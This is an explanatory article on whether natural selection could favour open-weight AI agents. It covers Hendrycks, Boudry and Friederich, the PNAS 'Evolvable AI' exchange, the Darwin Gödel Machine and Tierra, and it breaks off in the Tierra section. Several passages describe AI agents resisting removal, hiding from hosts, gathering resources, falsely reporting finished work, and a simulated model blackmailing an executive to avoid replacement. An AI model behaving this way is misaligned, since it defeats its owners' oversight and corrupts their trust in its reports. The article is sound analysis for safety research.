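# Natural selection among freely copied and modified AI agents

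## The argument and the biology it borrows

Natural selection changes the inherited traits of a population when members with certain traits leave more descendants than the rest. Biologists developed the theory for plants and animals, but it applies to anything that reproduces with inherited differences, and some researchers expect natural selection to act on AI systems too. Open-weight models are an obvious place to look for it, because their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and change them. A model becomes an agent when someone adds software and instructions that let it act over many steps, for instance by writing files, sending messages or renting a server.

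Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model and ten thousand people run it as an agent. One copy answers customers' emails from a rented server, another trades small sums on its owner's laptop, and a third has access to a cloud account and can start further copies of itself. Some owners fine-tune their copies, changing the model's weights through further training. Others only rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. If the company later regrets the release, it can take down the original file but cannot recall the downloads. A hosting firm can close its own customers' accounts and a court can order one owner to delete a copy, but neither can reach every laptop in every country.

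The argument that such a population would evolve in an unwelcome direction has five premises:

1. Copies of the agent multiply, whether people make the copies or the agents do.
2. The copies differ from one another.
3. A copy's descendants carry its differences. (A copy, its ancestors and its descendants together form a lineage.)
4. Some of those differences affect how long a copy keeps running and how many further copies come from it.
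5. The differences that help include a tendency to acquire resources, such as money and computing power, and a tendency to resist removal.

If all five conditions hold, agents that gather resources and resist removal make up a growing share of the population with each round of copying. This happens even if nobody wants such agents and no agent intends to spread.

Premises 1 to 4 restate the conditions for natural selection from evolutionary biology. Premise 5 is a claim about which traits help an agent survive and get copied, and it can't be derived from biology alone. Its best-known source is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argues that an agent people find hard to switch off will tend to outlast one they can switch off easily. But usefulness also gets an agent copied, as Hendrycks grants, and an owner may well delete an agent that resists being switched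 off. So whether premise 5 is true depends a good deal on who does the copying.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The most cited statement of the conditions for evolution by natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). Members of a population must differ in their traits (variation), members with different traits must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect (heredity). The population evolves while all three conditions hold. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so genes or culture would serve equally well. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under natural selection if one divides faster. Agents could likewise evolve without competing for computers, as long as one kind multiplied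 faster than another.

Lewontin's 1970 wording requires fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith considers too strict. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), he points out that if tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer brings any advantage. Only the trait has to be inherited, so a change that helped some agents survive a single wave of deletions could be common afterwards, even in surroundings where it doesn't help them.

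What the conditions amount to for an agent depends on which part of it changes. The table gives an illustration for each part.

| Part that changes | How copies come to differ | How descendants get the difference | How it could affect the number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An owner fine-tunes the model | The new copy runs from the same altered weight file | The model does paid work more reliably and earns more computing time |
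| System prompt | A person or another model rewrites the instructions | The new copy starts with its parent's text | The text tells the agent to keep backups on other machines |
| Software | A programmer or the agent edits the code | The new copy runs the edited program | A new routine restarts the agent after a crash |

Changes to the system prompt alone are enough. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of twenty agents work on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt. The researchers deliberately built in all three conditions, so the experiment shows that they can hold for such agents, but not how often they hold outside a laboratory.

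Heredity is the condition that an observer could most easily misjudge. An agent might survive because it runs on a server that everyone has forgotten, and the copies it starts there would survive for the same reason. Parent and offspring would resemble each other in their success, but the copies would not have inherited it, and a copy moved elsewhere would lose the advantage. The biologist John Endler, whose definition Godfrey-Smith quotes, excludes such cases by requiring a resemblance that is at least partly independent of shared surroundings.

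If hosting firms delete every copy they can find, the remaining copies will on average be harder to find. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling and treats it as only one part of natural selection, which also requires reproduction. The population has evolved only once the survivors have made copies that are also hard to find. The effect of deletion also depends on what is deleted. Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, which makes copies of itself, from the interactor, which deals with its environment as a unit and succeeds or fails there (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*). An agent's files correspond to the replicator and the running program to the interactor, so stopping the program without deleting the files does not end the lineage.

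### Measuring selection

Fitness is the average number of working copies that an agent leaves in the next generation. If agents of one kind each start five copies, and on average three can run and copy themselves in turn, that kind has a fitness of 3.

The selection advantage, written *s*, is how much more one variant multiplies per generation than its rivals. With *s* = 0.1, a favoured copy leaves 2.2 working descendants where an ordinary copy leaves 2. The ratio of favoured to ordinary copies grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation, or (1 + *s*)^*t* over *t* generations. In Lewontin's extreme example, evening primrose pollen with one version of a gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen with the other. That is an *s* of 1.7, which shifts the ratio tenfold in only 2.3 generations. With *s* = 0.1, the same shift takes about 24 generations.

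Whether a variant has a selective advantage depends on its environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman's group let an enzyme copy RNA molecules. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The experimenters could thus change the outcome of selection without altering the RNA, and people who control servers or payment systems might hope to do something similar with agents.

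Generation time is the time from the start of one copy to the start of its own copies. It can determine which of several equally fit variants becomes most common. In an example of Godfrey-Smith's, every individual splits into two, so types A and B are equally fit, but type A takes one day to split and type B takes two. Starting from one of each, after ten days there are 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B.

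Copy fidelity is the share of offspring that are exact copies of the parent, and a mutation is a change in what a copy passes on. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built very small language models that reproduce by writing out a program which trains the next model. One model wrote 20 offspring programs, of which 14 matched its own exactly, a copy fidelity of 70%. The other six contained errors, and none worked. In a longer program with some room for harmless errors, the word "ever" changed to "evs." in a comment, which the computer ignores. All 20 offspring of that mutant carried the same misspelling.

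Drift is change in a population through chance alone. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version of their experiment without payments. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of agents also chosen at random. After 25 rounds, only 6.7 of the 20 founding agents still had descendants, on average. So if one family of agents comes to dominate a small population, that alone is weak evidence that its traits helped it.

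### Selection, learning and redesign

A population of agents can get better at something in several ways, all of which people tend to call evolution. Selection changes the mix of copies while each copy stays the same. In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last, though no individual agent improved. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know the payment rules. Those with unhelpful prompts went bankrupt, and copies of the others replaced them. Selection may not explain the whole rise, however, because accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% when agents were removed at random. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but the model that reworded the prompts may have tended to make them more elaborate, and so more accurate, whichever agents survived. The evidence for selection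 is therefore the significant gap between the two final accuracies, 94% and 67%.

Learning happens within one copy of an agent, and later copies inherit it only if it is stored in something that gets copied. An agent that keeps notes during a long task and makes fewer mistakes by the end has learned, but if the notes disappear when the task is over, its copies begin where it began. In the system described in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, each network inherits its layout and training settings from its parent but trains its weights afresh, so it doesn't inherit the skill its parent acquired. Open-weight agents can pass on what they learn through fine-tuning, because the changes are stored in the weight file and included in every later copy of it.

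In redesign, a person or an agent alters the system on purpose, compares the results and keeps the version that does best. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the speed of selection, learning and redesign in a mathematical model of a population whose surroundings have just changed. A fraction *q*₀ of the population already has the behaviour that suits the new conditions. If selection acts alone, the time this group takes to spread grows in proportion to log(1/*q*₀). If *q*₀ is zero, the population never adapts, because selection cannot spread a behaviour that no copy has, and the model leaves out mutation, which could introduce one. If agents learn and pass on what they learn, each generation closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, and the population can adapt even when *q*₀ is zero. Agents that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the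 best adapt faster still.

This ranking holds only when learning is effective enough, and the model assumes that every attempt at improvement goes in the right direction. Lo and Zhao also find that when the evaluator that picks the best variant has the wrong target, more search brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner.

In practice the processes mix, as when an owner redesigns a copy by fine-tuning it and selection then acts on the result. Godfrey-Smith notes that natural selection does not need random variation, though it explains less of the outcome when the variation already tends to be useful. Suppose investigators find thousands of copies of an agent that hides from its hosts. Selection may have produced the hiding in small steps, or a programmer may have written it all at once, in which case selection would explain only why the agent is common.

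In human-directed selection, people choose which variants to copy, much as a farmer breeds cattle. In undirected selection, variants spread because they survive and copy themselves, whether or not people want them to. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call these the "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in *Evolvable AI*. Godfrey-Smith regards the distinction between natural and artificial selection as unimportant for biological theory, since the same recipe applies to both. But the distinction matters a great deal to anyone worried about AI agents, because a breeder who dislikes the results can choose different variants to copy.

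### Why perfect copying is not enough

A computer can copy a weight file without error. If an agent copied its own file and started the copy, and its descendants did the same, there would be 1,024 identical agents after ten doublings. Selection would have no differences to act on, which is why Hintze concludes that a language model that reproduces by copying its weight file replicates but does not evolve. The computer viruses of the 1980s also copied themselves from machine to machine but, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* notes, did not evolve. They still did harm, and a large population of identical agents could too, although it would not become better at spreading.

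Hintze's conclusion applies to a lineage that copies everything exactly and that nobody else alters. But the owners of the ten thousand agents in the example above have fine-tuned some of them and given others new prompts, and exact copying preserves these differences. Selection can then act on these differences until the fittest variant has taken over, and then stall unless someone supplies new variants. For open-weight agents, variation may thus come mainly from people or from agents that edit themselves, and hardly at all from copying errors.

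Errors can also be too frequent. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) lists a limit on the rate of variation among its conditions for adaptation, along with variation and differences in survival. If most offspring differ from their parent in ways that break them, as happened to the faulty copies of Hintze's first program, a lineage loses good designs as fast as they arise. Selection tends to lower error rates, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful. Hintze points out that a language model, unlike an organism, could reduce its own error rate to zero, and would then stop adapting in this way.

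Whether any of this should worry people depends on three questions that only actual cases can answer. The first is whether agents that gather resources and resist removal leave more working descendants than agents that simply please their owners, and how many more. The second is how fast this selection acts, given how long a copy takes to produce further copies and how often useful new variants appear. The third is how well the people who run the servers, accounts and markets that agents depend on can change which copies leave descendants, and whether they can do so before the population adapts to them.

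## The dispute over whether AI systems evolve by natural selection

People still do most of the copying of AI models, and they copy the ones that suit them. Some philosophers think this will keep agents obedient, much as breeding has kept dogs obedient. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, thinks competition will leave people too little choice about which models to copy. Both sides accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and both think agents that reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous. They disagree about whether selection by people can produce the same dangerous traits.

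### Competition as the selecting force

Hendrycks claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

The first claim rests on competition between firms and between armed forces. A company gives an agent some work because it is cheaper than staff. Managers check the results at first, but they stop after months without a mistake because checking costs money. They then set vaguer tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, and hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this fall behind those that do it, and governments face similar pressure from other states. Meanwhile, users adapt their agents to different jobs, and firms with poor designs copy better ones, which creates variation, inheritance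 and differences in fitness. Hendrycks uses "inheritance" loosely, so a model trained from scratch still counts as a descendant if its developers reuse an earlier model's architecture or training data.

The second claim is that agents with weaker constraints tend to win. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some profitable illegal ones, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general. As firms imitate whatever succeeds, weak constraints spread, even if no firm wanted a lawless industry. This assumes that the agent is good at judging the risk of getting caught. One that judges badly will get its owner fined or prosecuted, which gives rivals a reason not to copy it.

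Biologists can explain why animals help their relatives, or partners who can return a favour. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people from AI agents, because the agents are not related to us and may eventually have little to gain from our help.

He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. The definition covers a lion that kills another male's cubs and an agent that deceives its owner, but also an agent that does a job so well that it replaces a human worker. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even includes AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. An agent can therefore be selfish while doing what its owner wants, so the success of useful agents is not evidence that agents that resist their owners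 will also succeed.

Selfishness in this sense also doesn't always involve hoarding resources or avoiding shutdown. Hendrycks points out that an agent might leave more descendants by giving some of its resources to its offspring, or by sacrificing itself to save similar agents. So even if selection favours selfishness, premise 5, about gathering resources and resisting removal, doesn't follow.

His historical evidence comes from AI research. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Deep learning later displaced such systems because it performed better, although even its developers don't fully understand what the resulting systems do. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it isn't evidence that the newer systems became harder to switch off.

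Hendrycks anticipates the objection that people are breeding AI systems and can therefore breed safe ones. He thinks the breeders have little freedom, because an agent selected for restraint may lose to a rival's less restrained agent. Under this pressure, people select whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore does not separate artificial from natural selection, and says that nearly all industrial AI development could already count as natural selection. He sees the strength of that selection as the open question, and expects it to be stronger when agents adapt quickly, when there are many different agents and when competition is intense.

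### Cowen's request for a model

These are reasonable guesses about what makes selection strong, but they come without equations. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why Hendrycks reached such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have many such models.

Cowen wants any such model to include two assumptions. First, people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least early on, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Second, people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results. If AIs are indifferent to risk, such contracts might work as well as possible. If AIs dislike risk, they will do less work than they should, but still a fair amount. If they do no work, people may stop investing in them, so those AIs will not spread.

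A very small model shows what such an exercise could settle. Suppose resistance to removal lets a variant leave a fraction *a* more working copies than its rivals, but owners notice a fraction *d* of the resistant agents and delete them before they can multiply. The selection advantage of resistance is then

*s* = (1 + *a*)(1 − *d*) − 1,

which is negative whenever *d* is greater than *a*/(1 + *a*). If resistance brings 10% more copies, owners need to catch only about 9% of resistant agents to make it a handicap. If it doubles the number of copies, they must catch half. Neither Hendrycks nor Cowen estimates these quantities, and without them the argument can't tell us even the direction of selection.

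Cowen's two assumptions also depend on what people can observe. An agent can please its owner only through what it appears to do, and a contract can only reward results that someone measures. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread.

### Darwinian spaces and domesticated animals

The most detailed reply is *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the conditions are so easy to meet that one can infer little from them about which traits will evolve.

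To show this, they use the "Darwinian space" from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. Each dimension is a way in which a population can be more or less typical of evolution by natural selection. The dimensions include how faithfully parents' traits pass to offspring, how smoothly fitness changes when a trait changes slightly, and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Typical populations have plenty of variation, accurate but imperfect copying, and a fairly smooth relation between traits and fitness. Less typical populations include empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction.

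Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are some way from typical cases of natural selection. Natural selection mostly works on small changes, but engineers often make large, deliberate ones or replace a design altogether. Developers also borrow improvements from models that are not ancestors of their own, so lineages mix. Biologists call this horizontal transmission, and Boudry and Friederich think that a lot of it somewhat weakens natural selection.

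That last point is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, bacteria exchange genes all the time. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, by the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, makes the same comparison, but as a warning. A bacterium can acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from a quite different lineage, without waiting for the right mutation. Borrowing may make AI evolution less typical without making it easier to control.

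Boudry and Friederich consider the most important dimension to be how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can predict some effects of a change before they make it, and people can then choose among the results with a purpose in mind. This choice matters more than the source of the changes, because even if the variants arose at random, someone with foresight could keep the obedient ones.

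Their central charge is that Hendrycks changes definitions halfway through his argument. He starts with Lewontin's minimal definition, whose three conditions dog breeding satisfies. He ends by predicting selfishness, which biologists have good reason to do only when nobody guides the selection. In the wild, an animal that protects itself and secures food will almost always leave more offspring. Dogs that attack people often leave none, because their owners kill them or stop them from breeding. As a result, many breeds are meek and obedient, the reverse of what Hendrycks predicts.

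The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. They add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could do the same with AI.

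Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies and states competed, despite the pressure on firms to cut corners. Passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced it, and companies paid for failures. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed lapses in Pan Am's security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a much wider range of uses than a reactor and is harder to understand. But for most of history, breeders controlled which animals reproduced without knowing about genes, although their experiments could go wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous.

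The comparison with airlines is convincing for a large AI company, which has customers, regulators and a reputation, but less so for someone who fine-tunes an open-weight agent at home. That person may be anonymous, and the people the agent harms may not be its customers, so the harm may not lead to lawsuits or lost sales.

An agent that understood people were selecting for obedience might pretend to be obedient, and so undermine its own domestication. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent with this plan must already be selfish, so the plan can't explain how selfishness evolved. For natural selection to be responsible, agents would have to become gradually more deceptive over many generations while their designers failed to respond. This is a good reply to the claim that selection produced the first selfish agent, but it doesn't address the danger from an agent that some other process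 has made selfish. After an open-weight release, no designer can retrain every copy of such an agent.

Boudry and Friederich make one large concession to Hendrycks, that AI systems copying themselves without supervision could "go feral", as domesticated animals do when they regain control of their own reproduction. They would expect these systems to seek dominance and resist shutdown if they competed for computing time and money over many generations. They also think highly capable agents might instead plan their own successors as deliberately as engineers do. That would be less like blind evolution, but the agents still might not plan with people's interests in mind.

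### Whether breeding for intelligence erodes control

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper describes breeder and ecosystem scenarios. According to its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, human control erodes in ecosystem scenarios, where selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. The claim about selection rests partly on experiments with self-copying programs such as Tierra.

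Unlike Boudry and Friederich, the three scientists doubt that selection directed by people will stay that way. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits, such as milk yield, that have no effect on who controls them. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, which is largely why people control other species. In a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the three scientists say that such selection risks "closing the very gap that enables human control". *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, published by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an agent needn't be cleverer than people to harm them. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but has evolved to manipulate mammals.

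Boudry replies that ability does not bring a desire to dominate. Programmers improved chess computers for decades until they could beat any grandmaster, and these computers are as easy to control as ever. In his view, a drive for self-preservation must come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of undirected selection. PNAS published a shorter version of his argument as a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*.

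Chess is a good counterexample to the idea that all kinds of intelligence threaten control, because a chess program can't write an email or rent a server, however well it plays. But the PNAS paper's concern applies to abilities that would also help an agent escape, such as finding security flaws in software. Selecting for those abilities makes an uncooperative agent harder to contain. Whether it also makes an agent uncooperative is a separate question, and Boudry is right that the comparison with cattle does not settle it.

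The two sides come closest to a factual disagreement over deception. According to the PNAS paper, AI systems already show some competence at deceiving people, which would make it hard to select the safe ones. Boudry thinks that language models mostly continue the kind of story they find themselves in, and that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, which selects against deception. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that a moth's deceptive wing pattern exists because moths with the pattern left more offspring, whereas a deployed language model gains no descendants by misleading anyone. He cites the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that must survive.

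Drexler's description fits a model that a company trains, tests and replaces, but it fits open-weight agents less well. If an agent falsely reports that it has finished a job, and its owner is impressed enough to start five more copies, the false report has led to more copies of the agent. This doesn't require the agent to have any self-interest, because the owner's decision is enough to connect deception with copying.

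### The published reply and the appeal to precaution

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered the commentary in *Reply to Boudry*. They begin with the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The three scientists conclude that, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable policy is to prepare for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. They also find it alarming that they and Hendrycks share the "intuition" that regulators must act immediately.

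The conclusion is stronger than the principle they cite. The Rio wording applies to cost-effective measures, which leaves room to compare costs with benefits, but planning for the worst expert forecast does not. Boudry emphasises the neglected harms of precaution. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some governments suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more of them. He allows for a narrower rule, which he attributes to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, against catastrophic and irreversible risks. Precaution is a guide to acting before the facts are known, so it can't be used to determine whether selection among AI agents favours resistance to removal.

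Müller and colleagues also say that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning their visible behaviour, and that such tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this, but observes that breeders worked in the same way for thousands of years. The difference may lie in the number of copies, since a breeder who overlooks a rare defect doesn't reproduce it exactly in thousands of animals overnight. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. If owners then run 10,000 identical copies, each doing 100 tasks a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day.

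Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near because language models have copied themselves in tests, though they accept that this ability did not evolve. They also defend having asked, in their original paper, whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry had objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas people have controlled the whole history of AI. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant that the possible routes to a new disease were known before the pandemic and that stricter rules could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anyone had foreseen all the routes. His original objection still matters for the evolutionary argument, since a population that has only just begun to reproduce on its own has had little time to adapt.

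The dispute over precaution affects policy less than one might expect. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, which is among the measures proposed in the PNAS paper.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The PNAS paper describes some current AI techniques as "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, and one of its examples is a program that improves coding agents. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a single agent that used a language model to edit software. For each new agent, their program chose a parent from an archive of earlier ones. The parent examined the records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The program then tested the new agent, added it to the archive if it ran properly and could still edit code, and discarded it otherwise.

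Agents with high scores were more likely to become parents. To keep the search broad, the program reduced an agent's chances as it had more children, but never to zero. After 80 rounds, the best agents solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in existing Python code, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The results were worse when the agent making the changes could not itself improve, or when the researchers kept only the latest version instead of an archive. The weights of the underlying language models stayed the same, so all the inherited changes were in the surrounding software.

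Boudry denies that this is anything like an ecosystem. People chose the programming tests that largely determined which agents reproduced. The details of the experiment support him. The agents could rewrite their own code, but they could not change the rules for choosing parents or for keeping agents in the archive. Since the archive kept every working agent, none could gain by resisting removal. The agents also did not compete for money or computing power, and one that tried to gather resources would have gained nothing unless this improved its test score.

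The experiment shows that people needn't supply the variation. Agents made useful, heritable changes to themselves, and later agents built on those changes. If someone replaced the test scores with earnings, the same procedure would favour agents that earned more, by whatever means the experiment allowed.

Later systems leave still more of the search to machines. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring the productivity of an agent's clade (an ancestor and all its descendants). Another system, Hyperagents, can also modify its procedure for making modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Selection remains directed in both systems as long as people decide what counts as success. Who controls that decision is therefore a better guide to whether selection is directed than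 how much of the code an agent can rewrite.

### Who selects when thousands of people fine-tune?

With open-weight models, no single group decides what counts as success. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accuse Boudry and Friederich of assuming central control over copying. They say, in a passage Boudry quotes, that the process resembles ecology more than husbandry when users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify models cheaply.

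Boudry answers that humans are still doing the selecting even when many of them choose separately. Medieval farmers had no central breeding programme, and their crop varieties came from countless separate decisions, many of them unplanned. He also thinks that variety among owners makes a single selfish type of AI less likely, and compares this to how people have bred dogs in many different directions.

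Boudry and Friederich recall that Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder pursues a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without planning to, by favouring certain animals. Free fine-tuning by thousands of users looks like a mixture of the two, because each owner may know what they want from their own agent, but nobody is choosing what the whole population should become.

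Fine-tuning is a source of variation. Selection comes afterwards, when someone keeps the altered agent, deletes it or publishes it for others to copy. As long as people make those decisions for their own reasons, the selection is human-directed, and Boudry is right about the usual case. But a population of open-weight agents can also include several other cases.

| What happens | Who or what decides | Kind of selection |
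|---|---|---|
| Users download a fine-tuned agent because it answers questions well | Users, judging a trait that they want | Human-directed |
| An owner copies an agent that reports work it has not done | The owner, on false information | Human-directed, but in favour of a trait the owner doesn't want |
| An agent keeps running because its owner has forgotten it | Nobody | Undirected |
| A hosting firm deletes the agents that it can find | The firm, which unintentionally spares agents that hide | Undirected as far as hiding is concerned |
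| An agent rents a server and starts its own copies there | The agent | Undirected |

In the second case, human choice offers little protection even though a person makes every decision, because owners can only select against behavior they notice. A dog breeder can usually see whether a dog bites, but an agent's owner may be unable to check most of its work.

The owner's wishes may also conflict with everyone else's. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that online platforms might select agents for holding people's attention or evading filters, and that criminals might select them for attack. Boudry replies that this would still be breeding, and that the harm would come from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes. Even if he is right about who is to blame, such breeding can still produce the traits in premise 5. Owners have good reason to delete agents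 that resist them, but their choices can favour agents that resist removal by others. An owner running a fraud, for example, will want an agent that survives a hosting firm's attempts to delete it, and will make more copies of that agent.

Similarly, with resource gathering, owners will like agents that earn money and pass it on, but most will dislike agents that keep it. Differences among owners do not entirely prevent convergence, because owners who use agents for very different jobs may all want one that restarts after a crash and finds cheap computing time.

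A more practical test comes from a letter to PNAS. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the contrast between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They would examine an agent together with its surroundings for five properties:

- it can start new instances without a person's help
- its prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist in later copies
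- something produces variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning
- something selects among the variants, such as earnings, popularity or survival
- it has access to its environment, for instance through a web browser or cloud computers

A fine-tuned model that only answers questions on its owner's laptop passes on its altered weights, and users can select it by downloading it, but it can't start a copy of itself or rent a computer. An otherwise identical model with a cloud account and permission to launch programs may have all five properties. Both could belong to the same family of models, so one label for the whole family would be misleading.

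Rana and Singh propose limits on AI agents, including bans on acquiring cloud resources autonomously and on deploying themselves without supervision. Both bans would apply at the point where an agent begins to control its own reproduction, which is also where Boudry and Friederich draw the line between domesticated and feral. Letting people freely fine-tune agents doesn't by itself give the agents this control, but it can produce many variants whose owners differ in how carefully they watch them. A single careless or malicious owner could then give a variant the means to control its own reproduction.

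### Instrumental convergence

Agents might also come to gather resources and resist shutdown without any selection. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that an agent can more easily achieve almost any final goal if it keeps running, has plenty of resources and prevents others from changing that goal. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed it up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", a line that Boudry quotes in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*.

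An agent given a goal, such as keeping a shop profitable, can work out that it will fail if somebody switches it off and that more money or computing power would improve its chances. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and to acquire more than it currently needs, even though it doesn't value survival or wealth for their own sake. This can happen in a single agent on its first day, without other agents, inheritance or generations of selection, because planning can produce the behavior that differences in survival would otherwise produce.

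Boudry thinks the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". Animals have evolved lasting drives that apply in every situation. A chess program aims to win only in a figurative sense, and it won't resist being unplugged one move before checkmate. He recommends that designers give AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and remain subject to further instructions, and perhaps an explicit rule against resisting shutdown.

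He is also unimpressed by a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude, playing an email assistant at a fictional company, threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. He thinks the scenario pointed so plainly towards blackmail that the model was merely continuing the story. He still considers a model that can slip into such a role too risky to trust with unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

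How well these objections apply depends on the agent and on who controls its instructions. A chess program is a fair comparison for a system that answers one question and stops, but less so for an agent that works for days on a standing instruction to make money. A rule against resisting shutdown protects people only while it stays in place. Omohundro's own claim, as Boudry and Friederich quote it, makes an exception for AIs that people have explicitly built otherwise, but with open weights, anyone can undo that work by removing the rule from the system prompt or fine-tuning the model to ignore it.

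Hendrycks contrasts instrumental convergence with what he calls fitness convergence, the tendency of different lineages to evolve traits that help them spread. A planning agent might conclude that it should seize every resource within reach, but selection among many agents could eliminate this behaviour if it provoked rivals or led owners to delete the agent. Selection can also spread traits among agents that do not plan, as it does among viruses.

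Instrumental reasoning and natural selection could also reinforce each other. Boudry and Friederich object that an agent which hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish. Instrumental reasoning is one way the first such agent might arise. If its copies inherited its goal and its ability to plan, and hiding helped them survive, selection would make hiding more common.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving early and late members of a lineage the same task in the same environment. If instrumental reasoning alone explains resistance to shutdown, the earliest agents should already resist, and they should stop resisting when the task no longer gives them a reason to. If selection explains it, resistance should become more common over the generations, and the later agents should still resist after moving to a new environment.

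## Tierra and Avida, computer programs that evolved on their own

Since the early 1990s, researchers have observed thousands of generations of undirected selection in programs much simpler than AI agents, where it would be hard to observe. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built the first successful system of this kind, Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copy themselves. Tierra is part of the evidence behind Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning about ecosystem scenarios.

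### How Tierra worked

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started each run with a single program of 80 instructions. He had written it to help debug the system, and it could only reproduce. It located its first and last instructions, subtracted their positions to get its length, reserved a block of memory that long and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then ran as a separate program.

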